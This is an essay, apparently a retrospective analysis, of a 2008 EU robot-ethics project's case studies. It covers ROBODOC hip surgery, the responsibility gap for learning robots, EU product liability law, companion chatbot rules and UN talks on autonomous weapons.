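A critic could object that a method with eight principles and no order of priority can support almost any conclusion, since any of the 28 pairs of principles might conflict. One analyst could recommend black boxes in brain–computer interfaces because assigning responsibility requires evidence, while another could reject them to protect the privacy of brain data. Both would have applied the method correctly, and a government that asked for advice could pick the answer it preferred.

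The reply is that the project aimed to structure debate among people who disagree, so it should not be judged by whether it ends debate. A rule such as "choose whatever produces the most welfare" would settle the dispute only for people who accept it. A theologian, an engineer and a lawyer may never agree on such a rule, but they can agree that privacy and responsibility both matter and that anyone who sacrifices either should explain why.

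Participants in such a debate can make considerable progress without ranking the principles. If storing the recordings inside the device would establish responsibility just as well as sending them to the manufacturer, storing them in the device is better because it also protects privacy. The participants could narrow the conflict further by agreeing to keep only the last minute of data and to open the box only after an accident.

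Some disagreement would still remain. If a wheelchair injures a child and its user refuses to let anyone see the recording, somebody has to decide whether to access it anyway. The decision-maker can use the list of principles to identify what is at stake for the user and the child, but not to determine whose claim is stronger. Researchers at a workshop can leave that question open, but a court has to answer it, and lawmakers who want to spare courts the problem need a rule before the accident happens. The reply is therefore much more convincing for the project's discussions than for its policy recommendations.

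## The method applied to robots, and how its judgments of urgency have held up

The case studies in D5 apply the procedure to particular machines. Weber, Capurro and colleagues also judged how close these machines were to everyday use in 2008, and those judgments can now be tested against later events.

### How D5 sorted its cases

| Case | Judgment in 2008 | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Street-cleaning robots | Current or imminent | Prototypes in DustBot, an EU project that the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna coordinated |
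| Surgical robots | Current or imminent | ROBODOC, a robot for hip replacements, first used on a patient in 1992 |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | Current or imminent | Armed drones with pilots on the ground |
| Learning robots | More distant | Research robots |
| Robot companions | More distant | Sony's robot dog, Aibo |
| Adaptive teaching software | Long in use | Programs that adjust lessons to a pupil's answers |

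Some of these labels depend on how the technology is defined. Sony had already sold a companion of sorts, Aibo, which it promoted as a "best friend" (Capurro reproduces the abstract of a 2006 paper on Aibo by Maren Kraehling). Robot companions were distant only if the term meant a more capable machine, such as one that could hold a conversation or look after someone. Uncrewed combat aircraft were in use if a pilot on the ground chose the target, but not if the aircraft had to choose it itself.

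Learning robots and robot companions would not have been in D5 if imminence had been a strict test. They were probably included because of the other two criteria, novelty and social pervasiveness. In a 2006 abstract that Capurro also reproduces, Marino and Tamburrini wrote that robots and softbots that combine learning with planning and initiative can enter "cognitive interactions" that people have never had with any other non-human system. That makes the issue very new, and household robots could bring it into millions of homes. Starting early also made practical sense because engineers can change a laboratory prototype more cheaply than a product on sale.

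The project's original objectives had also committed it to studying learning robots and artificial companions. They included the accountability of artificial systems and people's emotional bonds with machines, which the project could hardly have covered otherwise.

Adaptive teaching software was an odd choice for a different reason. It had long been in use, so it was no longer imminent, and teachers had adjusted lessons to their pupils for centuries. But old software can still raise unresolved questions. For example, if a program gives a pupil easier exercises after a few mistakes, the pupil may never see the harder material needed to catch up.

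Imminence therefore influenced how the researchers described their cases more than which ones they studied. A year later, in the paper on brain–computer interfaces, Tamburrini applied this criterion more strictly and set cyborgs aside as too far in the future.

### ROBODOC at five levels

ROBODOC cut a cavity in the thigh bone for the stem of an artificial hip. The surgeon first chose an implant and its position on a three-dimensional model made from a scan of the patient. In the operating theatre, the surgeon opened the hip, clamped the bone to the robot and helped the robot match the real bone to the model. The robot milled the cavity by itself while the surgeon watched, ready to stop it. The surgeon then inserted the implant by hand.

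D5 examined the robot at five levels: ontological, epistemological, socio-cultural, legal and economic, and technology design. These headings come from the project, but this report reconstructs the questions and findings for each level from the headings' plain meaning and the record of the robot's use.

The ontological level concerns what kind of thing the robot is. ROBODOC was more than an ordinary drill because it moved the cutter without a human hand guiding it. But it followed the surgeon's plan and did not learn from one patient to the next, so it was much closer to an automatic milling machine than to a doctor. This level also covers how the robot represents the patient during the operation. ROBODOC worked from a model of a bone, and its cutting plan did not include the surrounding muscles and nerves.

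The epistemological level concerns what anyone can know about the robot's behaviour and its effects. Engineers could measure how well the cavity fitted the implant, but they could not tell from this whether patients would walk better. In a trial published in 2003, the surgeon Matthias Honl and colleagues compared 80 hip replacements done by hand with 74 that they planned to do with ROBODOC. They had to finish 13 of the 74 by hand because the system failed. The robot positioned implants more accurately, but the new hip later dislocated in 11 of the remaining 61 patients, compared with 3 of the 80 patients operated on by hand. Surgeons who operated again on dislocated hips found a torn tendon in a muscle that steadies the joint.

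The socio-cultural issues concern the robot's effects on people's expectations and working relationships. Patients may assume that the robot is safe because it is precise, and a hospital that owns one has little reason to correct them. Surgeons who rely on it may also lose practice in the manual technique. This matters because someone had to complete each of the 13 failed procedures by hand.

The legal and economic level concerns who pays, who profits and who is liable. A hospital that has bought an expensive robot needs to use it often to recover the cost, which gives it a reason to recommend robotic surgery. The German compensation claim over ROBODOC failed in 2006 because the doctors had told the patient about the risk of nerve damage, which was the injury the patient suffered. They should also have said that the method was new and might carry unknown risks.

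The technology design level concerns how engineers could have built the machine differently. Early versions of ROBODOC located the bone using metal pins, which surgeons had to insert in a separate operation and which could cause knee pain. A later version used points on the surface of the bone instead. Pain that had seemed to be a side effect of robotic surgery therefore came partly from one design decision. Engineers can also divide the work differently, for instance by letting the surgeon guide the cutter while the robot only keeps it within the planned area.

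Several recommendations follow from these findings:

- Doctors should tell patients that the method is new, how it compares with manual surgery and that some risks may be unknown.
- Hospitals should compare patients' long-term recovery, as well as the accuracy of the cut, before they adopt a robot widely.
- Surgeons who use the robot should keep practising the manual operation.
- Engineers should include the surrounding muscles and nerves in their safety analysis and let the surgeon take over at any point.

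The five levels help an analyst avoid treating ROBODOC only as a question of consent or only as a question of liability. But they are not fully independent, because most of the recommendations depend on the clinical results at the epistemological level. If patients had recovered better with the robot, the hospital's enthusiasm would have looked reasonable.

ROBODOC also shows a disadvantage of studying imminent technologies. By 2008 there was plenty of evidence because surgeons had already used the robot to operate on thousands of people, and German hospitals had largely stopped using it. The analysis could help future patients, but it came too late for those whose operations had supplied the evidence. David Collingridge had described this dilemma in 1980, writing that people can most easily change a technology when they know least about its effects.

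### Learning robots and the responsibility gap

A further problem with a learning robot is that even its maker may not know what it will do. Suppose engineers train a household robot to tell rubbish from things its owner wants to keep. From 1,000 labelled objects in test homes, it learns the rule that fits them best, which misclassifies 2% of them. The engineers then need to know how often the rule will be wrong in other homes.

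Learning theory gives a standard answer for a robot that chooses among a limited number of rules:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

N is the number of rules the robot could have chosen, m is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 possible rules, 1,000 examples and a δ of 5%, the last term is about 7%. The engineers can be 95% confident that the robot will misclassify no more than about 9% of objects.

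But this guarantee holds only if the objects in customers' homes come from the same mix as those in the test homes, and the engineers sampled them independently. If one customer keeps pills in a folded napkin, and nobody in the test homes did, the engineers can't use the 9% figure to predict whether the robot will throw the pills away. They can collect more examples, but they must always assume that future homes will resemble the larger sample. Even if that assumption is correct, the guarantee limits only the average number of errors. The engineers can't tell from it which objects the robot will get wrong, and losing the pills is much worse than losing an old newspaper.

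The engineers did not foresee this mistake, and the owner neither wrote the rule nor understood it, so it is unclear who is to blame. Andreas Matthias called this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004.

One response is to hold the robot responsible. Capurro includes an abstract by John Sullins, who argued that a robot could be a moral agent if it were significantly independent of its programmers, if people could explain its behaviour only by attributing good or bad intentions to it, and if it showed an understanding of its responsibility to others. The household robot does not meet the last condition. It also has no money, so blaming it would not compensate the owner.

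D5 relies on liability for its answer, and holds that there is no policy vacuum to fill because compensation can be separated from blame. The law already makes some people, such as dog keepers, pay for harm that they did not intend or foresee. Lawmakers can treat learning robots similarly by deciding which risks are acceptable, who should pay for the damage and how to share the cost. They do not need to trace each mistake to someone's bad decision. In another abstract that Capurro reproduces, Peter Asaro similarly suggests that legal theory may be more useful than moral theory for dividing responsibility in complex systems of people and machines.

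What the engineers knew also weakens the argument for a gap. They could not predict the loss of the pills, but they knew that the robot would make some mistakes in unfamiliar homes. They can be blamed for selling it anyway if the risk was unreasonable.

But D5's answer was too confident about the law of the time. European product liability rules date from 1985, and the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* describes their aim as a fair balance between consumers and producers. As part of that balance, producers had a defence if they could show that scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. The maker of a learning robot could try to use this defence whenever the robot did something unexpected. The victim could reply that everyone knows learning systems make mistakes, but a court would have had to decide. Lawyers also disagreed about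 whether software counted as a product at all.

### Learning systems since 2008

European lawmakers have since dealt with both of those weaknesses in a new product liability directive, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law. The directive treats software as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. This is close to D5's answer, although producers keep a version of the old defence.

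The new rules still leave gaps. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it loses a customer's money. The article gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. Many agents handle purchases, bookings or payments, so lost money may well be more common than injury.

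Another gap concerns harm that occurs before a system is sold. In October 2026, Jahangir (2026) reported in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents had intensified the debate over responsibility, including for harm during testing. Product liability generally applies to products that a company has put on the market or into service, so someone harmed during testing may have to prove negligence instead. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) described in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* a split among EU lawmakers over whether to bring such rules back. D5 was right that existing law could supply most of the answer, but the continuing debate suggests that some lawmakers still see a gap.

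These events also cast doubt on the label "more distant", though D5 applied it to robots and the recent disputes are mostly about software. Learning software was already common in 2008, when email programs learned to recognise spam from messages that users had marked, and Marino and Tamburrini had explicitly included softbots in their 2006 argument. Learning systems in general would therefore have been rated "current", even if learning robots were still mostly in laboratories.

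The project worried about household robots that kept learning from their owners, because such a robot could change after its maker had tested it. Developers of today's AI models usually do most of the training before release, so they can test the finished model and have less excuse for its mistakes. The assumption about familiar conditions still applies, however, because a model can fail in a situation that neither its training nor its tests covered.

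### Companions since 2008

Companionship also spread first through software. Companion chatbots, programs that people talk to for friendship or emotional support, had probably gained many users by October 2025, when California enacted a law with detailed rules for them. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could otherwise be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be children, they must also provide regular reminders to take a break.

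"More distant" was a fair description of talking companions in 2008, since such chatbots became popular only about a decade later. The main mistake was assuming that a companion would need a body. Researchers close to the project had reason to question this assumption. Another 2006 abstract in Capurro, by Barbara Becker, discusses conversational agents in the form of "robots as well as avatars". Jutta Weber, who later worked on D5, co-edited the issue in which Becker's paper appeared.

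Many of the ethical questions are the same for robots and chatbots. A lonely person can become attached to either, tell it secrets and suffer when the company changes or withdraws it. Other questions apply only to robots, such as whether a machine that helps someone out of bed could drop them. An analysis of robot companions was therefore still useful when chatbots arrived, provided someone noticed that it applied.

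### Military autonomy since 2008

D5's judgment about uncrewed combat aircraft was correct for remotely piloted aircraft, which armed forces already used. Autonomous attack has taken longer. On 21 November 2026, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike targets independently had been used in some conflict zones but were not yet widespread.

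Countries at the UN talks in Geneva agreed that week to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The talks are held under a weapons convention that 128 countries have ratified, and decisions require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the result.

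Liability is a much weaker answer for autonomous drones than for household robots. A manufacturer can compensate an owner for lost property, and an insurer can spread the cost. If a drone kills civilians, compensation does not settle whether anyone committed a war crime. A conviction would normally require proof of what a person intended or knew, and a commander could say that nobody expected the drone to choose that target. The responsibility gap is therefore most serious in a case that D5 classified as current or imminent, even though the project examined the gap mainly through learning robots.

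### What a wrong estimate would have cost

D5 gave no dates for "imminent" or "more distant", so later events can test the order it implied but cannot strictly prove either label wrong. Surgical robots have become routine, and surgeons now use the da Vinci system, which they control throughout the operation, more than two million times a year. But learning software and chatbot companions became widespread before autonomous combat aircraft or street-cleaning robots. DustBot's researchers tried out a rubbish-collecting robot in the Tuscan town of Peccioli in 2010, but people and driven vehicles still clean most European streets.

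These mistakes did the project little harm because it studied the distant cases anyway. Its argument about liability was available years before lawmakers began to debate AI agents. If the researchers had studied only imminent cases, they would have kept the street-cleaning robots but lost the two subjects on which legislators have since been most active.

Expecting a technology too late is also a worse error than expecting it too early. Researchers who expect it too early waste some time on a chapter that few people need, but if they expect it too late, people may start using it before anyone has worked out who should protect them or pay for any harm. This is a reason to study some distant cases even when attention is limited, especially if the same problem could arrive sooner in another form.

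A ranking could still do damage outside the project if policymakers took "more distant" as permission to wait. There is no evidence that D5 had this effect, and European governments had many other reasons to delay. A correct estimate of urgency also does not guarantee a timely response. Researchers identified military robots as an urgent problem in 2008, but Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, counted 2026 as the 14th year in which governments had only talked about autonomous weapons.
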